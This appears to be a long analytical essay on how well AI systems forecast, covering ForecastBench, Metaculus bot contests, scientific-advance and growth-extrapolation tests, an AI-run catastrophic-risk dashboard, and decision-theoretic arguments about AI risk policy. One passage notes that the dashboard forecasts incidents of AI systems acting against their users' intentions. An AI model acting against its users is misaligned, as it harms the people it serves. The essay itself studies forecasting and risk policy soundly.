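### The claim of parity with superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which tests AI systems on events whose outcomes nobody knows yet, so the systems can't have read the answers. Half the questions in each round are "dataset questions", which a program generates from records of things like share prices, economic statistics and armed conflict. The other half are "market questions", which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. One was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup.

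The institute reports results on a scale called the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Perfect forecasts score 100, and saying 50% every time scores 50. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) reports that superforecasters scored 68.9, the best AI system 68.8, ordinary people 62.8 and standard language models just over 61. The top two scores both correspond to a Brier score of about 0.097.

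In July 2026, the institute announced that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time, compared with about 15% for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system had also become the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which the institute considers a better test of judgment because many of them concern one-off events.

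Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected within days. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts all date from July 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated. The AI systems have kept improving since then and answer newer questions. The institute adjusts for differences in question difficulty but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The company has a commercial interest in the outcome, but the Good Judgment Project's experiments found that teams did better than people working alone, which supports that part of its objection.

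The institute planned a new round of superforecaster forecasts for fall 2026 but seems not to have published any results from it by early December.

### Beating the market price

Entrants in ForecastBench can see a market price for each market question, taken ten days before forecasts are due. A system can therefore do fairly well by copying the price. The institute found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

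*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) measures how much seeing the market price helps AI models forecast. ForecastBench's own basic models scored 51.5 on the Brier Index without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so on the whole the models' adjustments made their forecasts less accurate than the price itself.

Dominus then tested 527 entries against the market. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market and none were significantly more accurate. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close to a significant advantage, with Brier scores 0.022 and 0.017 better than the market's. Without the correction, both differences are significant. Dominus thinks these two uncorrected results are worth reporting because other people had singled out both entries before the analysis. But chance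 would produce about two such results even if no entry had a real advantage.

This test is harder than Dominus's summary suggests. ForecastBench compares each forecast with the market price on the day forecasts are due, which is ten days newer than the price entrants see. On the questions Dominus checked, the newer price had a Brier score of 0.077 and the older one had a score of 0.084. Cassi's system and the superforecasters would probably have a larger lead over the older price.

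Long-range technology questions rarely have a well-informed market to start from. The basic models scored a discouraging 51.5 without a market price, but they also lacked the search tools that a system like Cassi's uses. A fairer test would give the best systems their usual tools and hide all market prices.

### Bots against professionals

Metaculus avoids relying on an old human baseline by giving people and bots the same questions at about the same time. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the spring contest, in which ten professional forecasters faced a team of the ten best bots on 99 questions. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other. The bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts.

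For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 × ln(*b*/*h*), where *b* and *h* are the probabilities that the bots and the human professionals gave to the actual outcome. A score of −20 means the bots gave that outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and −1.25 means about 1% less. The table uses figures from Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026).

| Season | Bots' average score | Professionals significantly better? |
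|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots improved a great deal between mid-2025 and early 2026. The change from spring to summer is small enough to be due to chance. In spring, the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.9 to 2.4, so either side could have been modestly ahead.

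In the summer contest, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Adding more bots to the team made its score much lower, falling to −12.1 when all 274 were included. As in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, it helped to choose good forecasters before averaging their forecasts.

AI systems have done better in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest with hundreds of entrants, taking first, second and fifth place in September 2026. According to the Hindustan Times, Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in less than 150 hours with a couple of thousand dollars, and beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. This suggests much of the recent improvement comes from language models that anyone can use, though the winner of a contest that size usually needs some luck too.

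The cup covers about four months, and its human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, thinks people still forecast better than AI over periods of years, but good AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough to check.

### People with AI assistants

People can also use AI as an adviser. In a randomized trial with 991 participants, those who could consult an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo made forecasts 24 to 28% more accurate than participants who had a weaker model that gave no numerical forecasts. The researchers told one version of the assistant to reason like a superforecaster and another to be overconfident and neglect base rates, and both helped.

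The second version also worked despite giving bad advice, so it is hard to say why the assistants helped. People may have ignored the bad advice and used the background information, or they may have thought harder because they had something to argue with. The trial used only a few short-range questions and a model far weaker than today's. It didn't test whether a person who edits an AI system's forecasts improves them, which matters more when AI systems forecast about as well as professionals.

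### Predicting scientific advances

Long-range technology forecasting requires judging whether and when an invention will work. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested AI models on this with a question set called CUSP. They turned 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026, mostly in biology, AI and medicine, into 17,429 questions. Depending on the question, models had to predict whether an advance would happen, pick the method that would make it possible, propose a method themselves, or predict the date.

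The table shows results for advances published after each model's training data ended.

| Model | Whether it happens (chance = 50%) | Which method works (chance = 25%) | Median error in date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.1% | 79.2% | 6.5 months late |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.6% | 69.9% | 13 months late |
| DeepSeek R1 | 48.0% | 58.9% | 10 months late |
| GPT-4o | 51.9% | 53.0% | 26 months late |
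| GPT-OSS-20B | 52.6% | 46.6% | 12 months late |
| Llama 3.3 | 45.3% | 43.4% | 4 months late |

The models were good at recognizing a plausible method but no better than a coin toss at predicting whether an advance would happen. Always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time. The models also did worse when they had to propose a method instead of choosing one from a list. GPT-5.4's proposals scored only 3.3 out of 10 for similarity to the method scientists used.

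Lack of information explains only part of this. For a sample of 500 advances, Wu and colleagues let the models search for material published before their training data ended. This raised GPT-5.4's score on dates by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. An unrestricted search, which could find the answers, added another 0.44.

The yes-or-no results may make the models look worse at forecasting than they are. One question was whether a study would show by December 2025 that certain drugs strengthen the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl in mice without adding to the side effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 answered "no" on the grounds that such an exact finding was unlikely to appear by then, which is reasonable for most specific findings, but the study did appear. The questions whose correct answer was "no" came from altering the details of real findings, so a model could recognize a promising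 line of research and still get both versions wrong. GPT-5.4 was right only about 50% of the time even on advances published before its training data ended, which suggests that these questions test knowledge of fine details as well as foresight.

The forecasts were also bound to look somewhat late, because CUSP's date questions cover only advances that had already happened. Suppose 100 possible advances are each equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would give a median of five years for each. If researchers check after two years, about 20 will have arrived, all of them earlier than the forecaster's median.

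The models were also poorly calibrated on the yes-or-no questions, with an average gap of 16 to 31 percentage points between their confidence and their accuracy. On yes-or-no questions about 100 advances in AI, people with the same documents as GPT-4o answered 73% correctly, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o. The participants answered after many of the advances had happened, though. Wu and colleagues asked them to skip any they recognized, but general knowledge of recent progress may still have helped. GPT-4o is also an old model, so the comparison shows little about the best current ones.

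### When fast growth stops

Forecasting a technology often means judging how long rapid growth will last. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) gave about 30 language models the early part of a series of numbers and asked for a range of likely future values, from the 10th to the 90th percentile. When growth was exponential and might suddenly stop, more capable models made worse long-range forecasts.

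In one test, the models received data on 12 weeks of rising measles cases from one of 1,339 seasonal outbreaks in the United States between 1928 and 1962. More capable models were more accurate when forecasting two weeks ahead, with a rank correlation of 0.64 between capability and accuracy. At 20 weeks, they were less accurate, with a correlation of −0.41. Merrill and colleagues found the same reversal in data on COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation. The reversal did not appear when growth was linear before the drop.

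More capable models were better at recognizing exponential growth, but they extended it too far. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might end Brazil's hyperinflation in the 1980s, but it still extrapolated the trend and gave median forecasts about seven million times too high.

Yes-or-no questions can hide a forecast range that is far too wide. Suppose two models forecast the size of an outbreak that ends with 100 cases. One put the 90th percentile at 500 cases and the other at 5 million. Asked whether there would be more than 50 cases, both might have given a probability of 95% and received the same excellent Brier score. A score for the whole range would penalize the second model heavily. ForecastBench has used only yes-or-no questions so far, though the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, plans to add questions about ranges.

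Most of these tests used unlabeled numbers and gave the models little time to reason. Telling the models that the numbers were COVID-19 cases, and from which country, fixed the problem, but the equivalent hint did not help with hyperinflation. The newest models may also behave differently.

Language models have erred in the other direction on AI progress, expecting it to be slower than it was. In April 2026, the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of using a computer, was 79.6%. Wu and colleagues asked models when the best score would reach 83%. It reached 83% in May, earlier than every model had predicted. AI forecasters also shared people's low expectations for the Millennium Prize Problems.

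These two errors can coexist. A model given only a row of numbers tends to continue the pattern, while one asked to forecast a named milestone can draw on the usual advice to be cautious. Metaculus's standard instructions for its own bots, which Wilson reproduces, include a reminder that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. Telling a model to assume fast AI progress doesn't solve the problem, because the model then tends to raise every AI-related estimate without working out what fast progress would imply.

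### Conditional and causal questions

Researchers have much less evidence on whether AI systems can predict what would follow from a given event or policy. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested this in about 2025, the models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute is preparing a new test. Forecasts of a policy's effects are even harder to check, because researchers can't observe the same world both with and without the policy.

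In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) tested language models on Freeciv, a strategy game in which several civilizations build cities, develop technology and fight. They stopped games at turn 60, gave the models a written report on each one, and asked about the next 30 to 210 turns. For causal questions, they copied the saved game, either switched a civilization's government to a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury, and let the copy continue. This let them see what happened both with and without the change.

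On questions without a change, nine selected models had an average Brier score of 0.205 at 30 turns and 0.264 at 210 turns. The second score is slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

On causal questions, all nine models benefited on average from learning about the change, by the researchers' measure. As a check, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 a prompt with similar wording but no real change, and its Brier score fell only from 0.169 to 0.165. When the prompt described the switch to a republic, the score rose to 0.360. The model was therefore responding to the change itself, but a score that high doesn't show that it could predict the effects well.

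Lee and colleagues call these causal tests a demonstration. Freeciv's computer-controlled players follow fixed rules, while governments and companies adapt to a new policy. The game is most useful for finding systems that can't predict the effects of a simple change, since those systems are unlikely to do better at predicting the effects of an AI treaty.

FutureSearch already sells "decision forecasts". Its *Introducing Decision Forecasts* says the system can estimate what a decision would cause if one person makes the decision, the forecaster has the full context, the decision comes soon and it is hard to reverse. These conditions make it less likely that the choice reveals something the forecaster didn't know. A foundation's grant might meet them, but a law pausing AI development would not, because many legislators would have to agree and a later legislature could repeal it.

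### Models that have read nothing recent

ForecastBench's human comparison began in 2024, so none of the human forecasts it has scored looked more than about two years ahead. Language models might let researchers test longer-range forecasting without waiting years for the results. Developers can leave everything written after 2013 out of a model's training data, and researchers could then ask the model about technology in 2023 and score its answers the same day. Human forecasters can't be tested this way because they can't forget ten years of news.

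In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) trained a model on dated web text in chronological order and saved a version after each year of text from 2013 to 2024. When teaching it to follow instructions, they left out examples that mentioned later events.

The models are still weak by current standards. On seven tests of common sense and basic reasoning, the 2024 version averaged 58.1%, compared with 69.2% for Gemma 3 4B, an ordinary model of about the same size. The earliest versions, which would allow the longest forecasts, were also trained on the least text. Kelly and colleagues tested the models on stock returns, not on technology, so nobody yet knows how well they would forecast inventions. If they forecast badly, that might just be because they are small.

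The main danger is that information from after the model's cutoff date leaks in. A web page from 2012 may include a paragraph someone added in 2020, and the same problem affects systems that search for old documents. Questions can leak information too. Asking a model with a 2013 cutoff whether a chatbot will have 100 million users by 2023 suggests that chatbots will be important. One safeguard is to generate questions by a fixed rule, or to take them from lists that people wrote at the time. Another is to look for suspicious successes. If a model with a 2013 cutoff confidently predicts a pandemic in 2020, later information has almost certainly leaked in.

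Even without leaks, developers have only one history to test a system on. If they keep adjusting it until it predicts 2013 to 2023 well, it may have learned the peculiarities of that decade. They would need to set aside some questions, and ideally some whole fields of technology, until they had finished adjusting it.

### A dashboard of catastrophic risks

The Forecasting Research Institute already uses AI systems for the questions that are hardest to check. In September 2026, it launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which regularly asks four leading language models for the probability of various disasters and publishes the median (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026). At launch, the models were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

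The table shows AIRO's first forecasts of a catastrophe caused by AI that kills at least 10% of the world's population. LEAP's experts answered a similar question in May and June 2026. The last column converts AIRO's figures into a constant yearly risk for the period since the previous date.

| Deadline | AIRO | LEAP experts | AIRO's implied yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | – | 0.01% |
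| End of 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 0.14% |
| End of 2050 | 6% | 2% | 0.29% |
| End of 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 0.14% |

AIRO's figures imply that the danger will be greatest between 2031 and 2050. This view is at least coherent, since someone could believe that AI will become dangerous in the 2030s and that by 2050 people will either have learned to control it or have already suffered the catastrophe.

The four models' forecasts for 2050 varied widely around the median, from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The models come from only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, so they may share mistakes. All four have probably been exposed to published estimates by human experts, which could influence their answers as market prices influence entrants in ForecastBench. Their developers also train them in how to discuss AI risk, which could shift their forecasts for reasons unrelated to evidence.

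The institute cites AI systems' performance on ForecastBench as a reason to take the forecasts seriously. This is a weak argument for the 2050 and 2100 figures because ForecastBench tests short-range questions, and in the XPT, short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risk. Also, AIRO uses general-purpose models, while the systems that matched superforecasters included specialized ones like Cassi's.

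If no catastrophe happens by the end of 2030, that will barely help decide between the experts' 0.3% and AIRO's 0.47%, because the outcome is only about 1.002 times as likely under the experts' forecast. The dashboard also has AIRO's forecasts of smaller incidents, which are easier to test. They cover epidemics, cyberattacks and AI systems that act against their users' intentions, at thresholds such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, and some have deadlines only six months away. A record of accurate forecasts about these incidents would be modest evidence that AIRO's forecasts of catastrophes are accurate too, provided the two kinds of event have similar causes.

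AIRO also makes a forecast about AI progress that can soon be checked. In September, the models' median forecast was that the best AI system would score 176 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of performance on many tests, by March 10, 2027. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, its estimated probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.4. If AI systems keep underestimating AI progress, the actual score will tend to exceed their median forecast, and by the models' own reasoning, their risk estimates were too low.

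## When a better forecast changes the best action

In September 2026, AIRO's language models put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 6%. LEAP's experts had put it at 2%. Learning which figure was closer to the truth would reduce the risk only if someone with a budget or a vote acted differently as a result. Decision theorists can measure how much a forecast improves decisions, and by that measure a forecast can become more accurate without becoming more useful.

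### The value of information

The value of information is the expected gain from being able to choose differently after learning something. It equals how well someone can expect to do with the information minus how well they can expect to do without it, assuming they make the best choice in each case.

Suppose a government can fund only one of two programs to prepare for a dangerous technology. Program A prevents 2 units of harm if the technology arrives early and none if it arrives late. Program B prevents 1 unit either way. The government thinks there is a 30% chance of early arrival, so A would prevent 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 units on average and B would prevent 1. It chooses B, and would switch to A only if the chance of early arrival rose above 50%.

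The table shows what the government would gain by getting a forecast before it chose.

| Effect on the 30% estimate | Average harm prevented | Value of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 1 | – |
| Moves it to 20% or 40%, equally often | 1 | 0 |
| Moves it to 70% a quarter of the time and about 17% otherwise | 0.25 × 1.4 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Reveals the answer | 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.3 | 0.3 |

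The forecast that moves the estimate to 20% or 40% is worthless here because B is the better program at both figures. Even perfect knowledge is worth only 0.3 units, so the government shouldn't wait for it if the delay would lose more than that.

Accuracy scores don't measure whether a forecast changes the best action. The worthless forecast, which would move the estimate to 20% or 40%, would improve the government's expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.20. A forecast that moved the estimate to 60% one time in ten and to about 27% otherwise would improve the score by the same amount, but it is worth 0.02 units because it sometimes leads the government to choose A. For a different government, which would change its plans if the chance fell below 25%, the first forecast would be useful and the second worthless.

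In 1953 the mathematician David Blackwell worked out the conditions under which one source of information is better than another for every decision. For many pairs of sources, including these two forecasts, which one is better depends on the decision. A funder therefore can't tell from a Brier score how much a forecasting project is worth, and has to ask which decisions are close enough for the forecasts to change them.

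### Whether modest short-range gains are enough

Karger and colleagues argue that even modest gains in foresight, limited to one to five years ahead, would save a huge number of lives on average. In their engineered-pathogen example, better methods cut the risk by 2.3 percentage points more than ordinary expert advice would. With a billion lives at stake, that saves 23 million on average.

In the example, ordinary advice cuts the risk by 2 points. Karger and colleagues multiply that cut by 1.2 for better estimates of what policies would do, 1.25 for better explanations, 1.1 for better questions and 1.3 for more accurate forecasts, which gives about 4.3 points. Together, the four improvements would save 23 million more lives than ordinary advice. More accurate forecasts alone would raise the cut to 2.6 points and save 6 million more lives than ordinary advice.

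Even for that smaller gain, if the best alternative policy would cut the risk by 5 points, more accurate forecasts would have to lead the official to switch to it in one case out of five. If ordinary advice achieves nothing because there is no money to act on it, the estimated gain is zero whatever the values of the four factors.

Supporters can reply that forecasting would be worth funding even if the factors were far off. If accuracy contributed only a thousandth of that 0.6 points, it would save 6,000 lives on average, which would easily justify a project costing a few million dollars. But the same reasoning supports any project with a tiny chance of reducing the risk, such as stockpiling masks or developing vaccines. To justify funding forecasting instead, supporters need evidence that it reduces risk more per dollar than those projects, and guessed factors can't provide that.

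The argument also assumes that short-range forecasts can largely replace long-range ones. For this, Karger and colleagues rely on a mathematical model by the economists Millner and Heyen (*Prediction*, 2018). In the model, a decision-maker must keep adjusting to a changing world, like a town deciding how high its flood barrier should be. The town's loss grows with the square of the gap between the barrier's actual height and the best height. The cost of changing the height also grows with the square of the change, so raising the barrier by ten units at once costs ten times as much as raising it by one unit in each of ten periods. This favors long-range forecasts, because early warning lets the town build gradually.

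In each period, the town gets new forecasts for every future period. Millner and Heyen gave the decision-maker a fixed total amount of forecast precision to divide among horizons. In their main calculations, the best division put most of the precision into forecasts one to four periods ahead and very little into those more than ten periods ahead, even when changes were very expensive. Errors in long-range forecasts did limited damage because accurate short-range forecasts later corrected them.

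This supports Karger and colleagues' position when officials can adjust a policy, such as the rules for screening DNA orders, but much less when people make a decision only once. In its summary of the research, the American Economic Association gives the example of farmers, who can't change their crops halfway through the season if the weather turns out badly.

Millner and Heyen also assume that a mistake of a given size is equally bad whatever the state of the world, and that the decision-maker cannot influence what is being forecast. They consider the model suitable for a small country adapting to climate change, but not for the world trying to limit it. Efforts to prevent extinction violate both assumptions, because they aim to change the risk and because next year's forecast cannot help correct a mistake that causes extinction.

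### When a rough estimate is enough

Some measures are worth paying for even if the risk is low, so a more precise estimate wouldn't change the decision. Shulman and Thornley argue this in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, using the cost-benefit method that US agencies apply to road safety and pollution. They consider a ten-year package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, including prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade.

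They calculate the benefit to Americans as follows:

1. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five of every nine people, so the package lowers each American's chance of dying by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
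4. If the benefit arrives only after ten years and loses 7% of its value each year, it is worth $646 billion today.

The package therefore passes the test under cautious assumptions. With a cut of 0.5 points, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, which Shulman and Thornley find more reasonable, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

The result of this calculation depends on how much the package reduces the risk, not on the overall level of risk, which Shulman and Thornley put at about 1.85% per decade using Ord's figures. The package breaks even if it reduces the risk by about 0.062 percentage points. If it removes a tenth of the risk, it is worth buying as long as the risk is above about 0.62% per decade. In that case, a forecast that lowered the estimate from 1.85% to 1% would not change the decision, but one that lowered it to 0.3% would show that the package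 cost more than it was worth to Americans.

The least well-supported number is the 0.1-point cut in risk. Shulman and Thornley call it a low bar and say they lack the space to defend it fully. An official considering the package would probably learn more from a better estimate of how much it would reduce the risk than from a better estimate of the risk itself.

Part of their case doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented event. One estimate put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have happened about once a century. Reducing the yearly chance of such a pandemic from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the package's pandemic measures would cost.

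The disagreement between superforecasters and AI experts in the XPT makes a large difference to the estimated value of reducing AI risk. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* applies the same method to the superforecasters' low estimates, in calculations that the author says are unchecked. On those estimates, a 1% relative reduction in the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050 would be worth up to $8.4 billion to the US government. The superforecasters gave such a catastrophe a 0.73% chance. The AI experts gave it 5%, which would raise the value to about $58 billion.

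If a program could achieve that cut for $5 billion, it would be worth funding no matter which group was right, so the official in charge would gain nothing from settling their disagreement. If the program cost $20 billion, it would be worth funding only if the experts were right, and a better forecast could be worth billions. Matt Clancy's estimate of the returns to science is a real example, because it depended heavily on which group he believed.

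Rough estimates may also be enough to set priorities between very different risks. The same proportional cut in natural risks, such as asteroids, would be worth only about $0.17 billion. Even if superforecasters had overestimated the risk from AI tenfold, cutting it by the same proportion would still be worth more.

*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive justifies urgent research and precautions. It doesn't specify which precautions to take. A low threshold can settle whether to act on AI, but choosing between safety research, stricter licensing and a pause requires knowing what each would do.

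### Predicting what a policy would do

A probability of disaster doesn't show how much any policy would change it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends asking how forecasts would change under different policies. But an ordinary conditional forecast can give the wrong answer to that question even when it is perfectly accurate.

Suppose governments are considering a treaty on a new technology that might be very dangerous. They are much more likely to sign if they see evidence of danger.

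| | Very dangerous technology | Less dangerous technology |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the technology is of this kind | 20% | 80% |
| Chance that governments sign | 60% | 10% |
| Risk of catastrophe without the treaty | 10% | 1% |
| Risk of catastrophe with the treaty | 5% | 0.5% |

The treaty halves the risk of catastrophe whether or not the technology is very dangerous. But there is a 60% chance that the technology is very dangerous if governments sign, compared with 10% if they don't. A forecaster who knew these numbers would give catastrophe a 3.2% chance if governments sign and a 1.9% chance if they don't. An official who thought the treaty caused this difference would oppose it.

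The official needs to compare the risk if governments signed regardless of the danger, which is 1.4%, with the risk if they never signed, which is 2.8%. Scoring the original forecasts of 3.2% and 1.9% would not reveal the problem, because both are correct answers to the questions the forecaster was asked.

Asking about a policy that takes effect immediately, as Karger and colleagues propose, avoids this problem. The ordinary conditional forecast is also less misleading if the forecaster knows everything the governments will base their decision on. In the example, a forecaster who already knew that the technology was very dangerous would learn nothing from the signing, and would correctly give risks of 5% with the treaty and 10% without it.

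A reader's comment on a 2024 essay about AI risk describes a related mistake. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth, people would probably try to deflect it. Forecasters who expected them to succeed would estimate a very low risk, but that would be a bad reason to cancel the mission. Some XPT participants worried less about AI because they expected governments and companies to hold back dangerous systems, so their low estimates are a poor argument against government action.

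The commenter doubts that anyone can define the risk from AI without safety work. Companies want their products to follow instructions, so some safety work is part of ordinary development. That makes a single probability of doom hard to interpret, but one can still compare two specific policies.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue more broadly in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base decisions on any of the available estimates. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in three ways: with data on similar past events, a reliable model, or a record of accurate judgment.

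Asteroid researchers have observed thousands of small impacts, can estimate from these how often larger ones occur, and can calculate roughly how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. For AI, Narayanan and Kapoor find no model of how people would lose control of a superintelligent system, and no suitable past events, since the extinction of animal species and the Industrial Revolution are little guide to either the technology or its control. The only remaining basis for trusting a forecast is the forecaster's record, and they doubt that skill at predicting elections carries over to predicting extinction.

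Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a forecaster can have a good record and still seriously exaggerate small risks. In their example, the true probabilities of the questions are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. One forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same except that they never give less than 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million questions to tell the two forecasters apart with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

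Those numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so chance differences on ordinary questions obscure the small difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, their Brier scores would differ only on the rare events. Even then, it would take about 120,000 questions for the expected gap to reach two standard errors, and only about 1,200 of those would concern events with a true probability below 1%. A good score on these questions also wouldn't show that the forecaster could judge the risk of extinction.

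Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and because the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism. They acknowledge reasons to suspect that the estimates are too low, but put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict what people can do. They consider it illegitimate for a government to limit people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

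They reissued the essay in October 2026, when politicians and the public were paying much more attention to these probabilities. In a new preface, they write that the estimates are still "not the result of a validated model or method", but make clear that they don't object to forecasting in general. Narayanan advises LEAP, and the essay recommends forecasts of AI capabilities and economic effects.

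Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The best reply is that not knowing a probability is different from knowing that it is low. A reader asked why governments shouldn't also require policies to work well if the risk is high. A policy that costs little and does little would look sensible if the risk is negligible but disastrous if it is high.

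Refusing to state a number doesn't remove the need for judgment either. An official who decides against a restriction because its downsides outweigh its benefits is assuming that the risk, or the restriction's effect on it, is too small to justify it. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. That is a forecast of how a policy would affect an unprecedented event, and they have no validated method for making it.

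The objection is strong when a decision depends on the exact number. For the $20 billion program, the answer depends on whether the superforecasters or the experts are right, and nobody can reliably tell which. Narayanan and Kapoor favored the superforecasters because earlier research found them more accurate than domain experts, but the two groups were about equally accurate on the XPT's first resolved questions. The objection is much weaker against the $5 billion program, because both groups' estimates support it.

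Their argument about legitimacy would still apply if the forecasts were better. People who lose money or freedom because of a policy deserve an explanation they can examine, and a number from accurate forecasters isn't one. Karger and colleagues partly agree, since they want tournaments to reward persuasive explanations as well as accuracy.

### Plans that work in many futures

Officials can avoid some of these arguments by choosing plans that do reasonably well whatever happens. Suppose the government deciding between programs A and B finds a third option, C, which prevents 1.6 units of harm if the technology arrives early and 0.9 if it arrives late. With a 30% chance of early arrival, C prevents 1.11 units on average, more than A or B. It also falls at most 0.4 units short of the best choice, while A and B can each fall a full unit short.

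Having C available makes forecasts less valuable. The value of perfect knowledge falls from 0.3 to 0.19. The value of the forecast that sometimes moved the estimate to 70% falls from 0.1 to 0.0025, because at 70% A is barely better than C.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that governments invest in technical staff, the ability to test AI systems, and forums for international coordination. These would be useful whether transformative AI arrived in 2030 or 2050. The case for other policies depends on the date. Strict near-term safety requirements make most sense if transformative AI is coming soon, while a later arrival favors waiting to see how jobs change.

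For policies that depend on when AGI arrives, the report recommends deciding in advance what evidence would trigger a review. Possible triggers include AI systems completing software projects that take people several weeks, and AI automating more than half of AI research. Forecasting would then help officials decide what to watch and when to reconsider a policy, a more modest job than predicting the year AGI arrives.

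Planning for many futures still involves probabilities, because leaving a future out treats it as too unlikely to matter. In 2013, Tetlock tried to write a paper with Nassim Taleb, who argues that institutions should be able to withstand shocks nobody can predict. They never finished it, partly because Tetlock didn't think preparing for such shocks was a workable alternative to estimating probabilities. Protecting institutions against every extreme event is very expensive, so someone has to decide which protections come first.

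People also disagree about whether preparing too late is worse than preparing too early. Preparing too late for a dangerous AI system could be catastrophic, while a testing laboratory built too early would still be useful. But premature regulation can favor large companies over small ones and prevent beneficial research, and nobody will see what was lost. If planners count only the harm from being unprepared, they can justify almost any precaution. A plan like C is very attractive when it exists, but there may be no good middle option between pausing AI development and allowing it to continue.

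### How forecasts can increase the risk

In theory, a well-calibrated forecast can't harm a single rational decision-maker, who can always ignore it, but it can make several competing decision-makers all worse off. Suppose two companies believe that AGI is ten years away, and each plans to spend a year testing its system before release. If a better forecast convinces them that AGI is only two years away, both might skip the tests for fear of losing the race, which would put everyone in more danger.

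Forecasts can also speed up the technology they describe. Predictions of rapid AI progress attract money and talented people, which may make progress faster. Gordon Moore said that his prediction about computer chips became more or less self-fulfilling, because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep pace. This helped chip makers and their suppliers coordinate, but the same effect would be much less welcome with a dangerous technology.

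Better forecasts of danger could have the opposite effect. Shulman and Thornley note that the companies or countries most likely to release a dangerous system are those that most underestimate its risks. Suppose the true risk is 5%, five companies estimate it at 1%, 3%, 5%, 7% and 9%, and each will release its system if its estimate is below 4%. The two with the lowest estimates will go ahead, but none would if they all relied on the average estimate of 5%. Whether a public forecast helps may therefore depend on whether companies mainly learn from it how close the technology is or how dangerous it would be to release.

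Some forecasts could help people deliberately cause a disaster. Karger and colleagues say it would be reckless to hold a contest to predict which pathogens someone could most efficiently edit to cause maximum harm. Even a forecast of when a benchtop machine will be able to assemble a virus genome could help a terrorist plan around the rules as well as help officials write them.

They reject both allowing all research, which would let through work that does more harm than good, and banning anything with a conceivable misuse, which would prevent nearly all useful work. They suggest going ahead unless leading scientists in the field raise concerns. They say this is already happening with engineered pandemics.

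The XPT's funders worried about such hazards, so the organizers left catastrophic risks from pathogens out of the main tournament and asked about them in a single survey afterward. This caution meant that participants could not challenge each other's answers on one of the most important questions.

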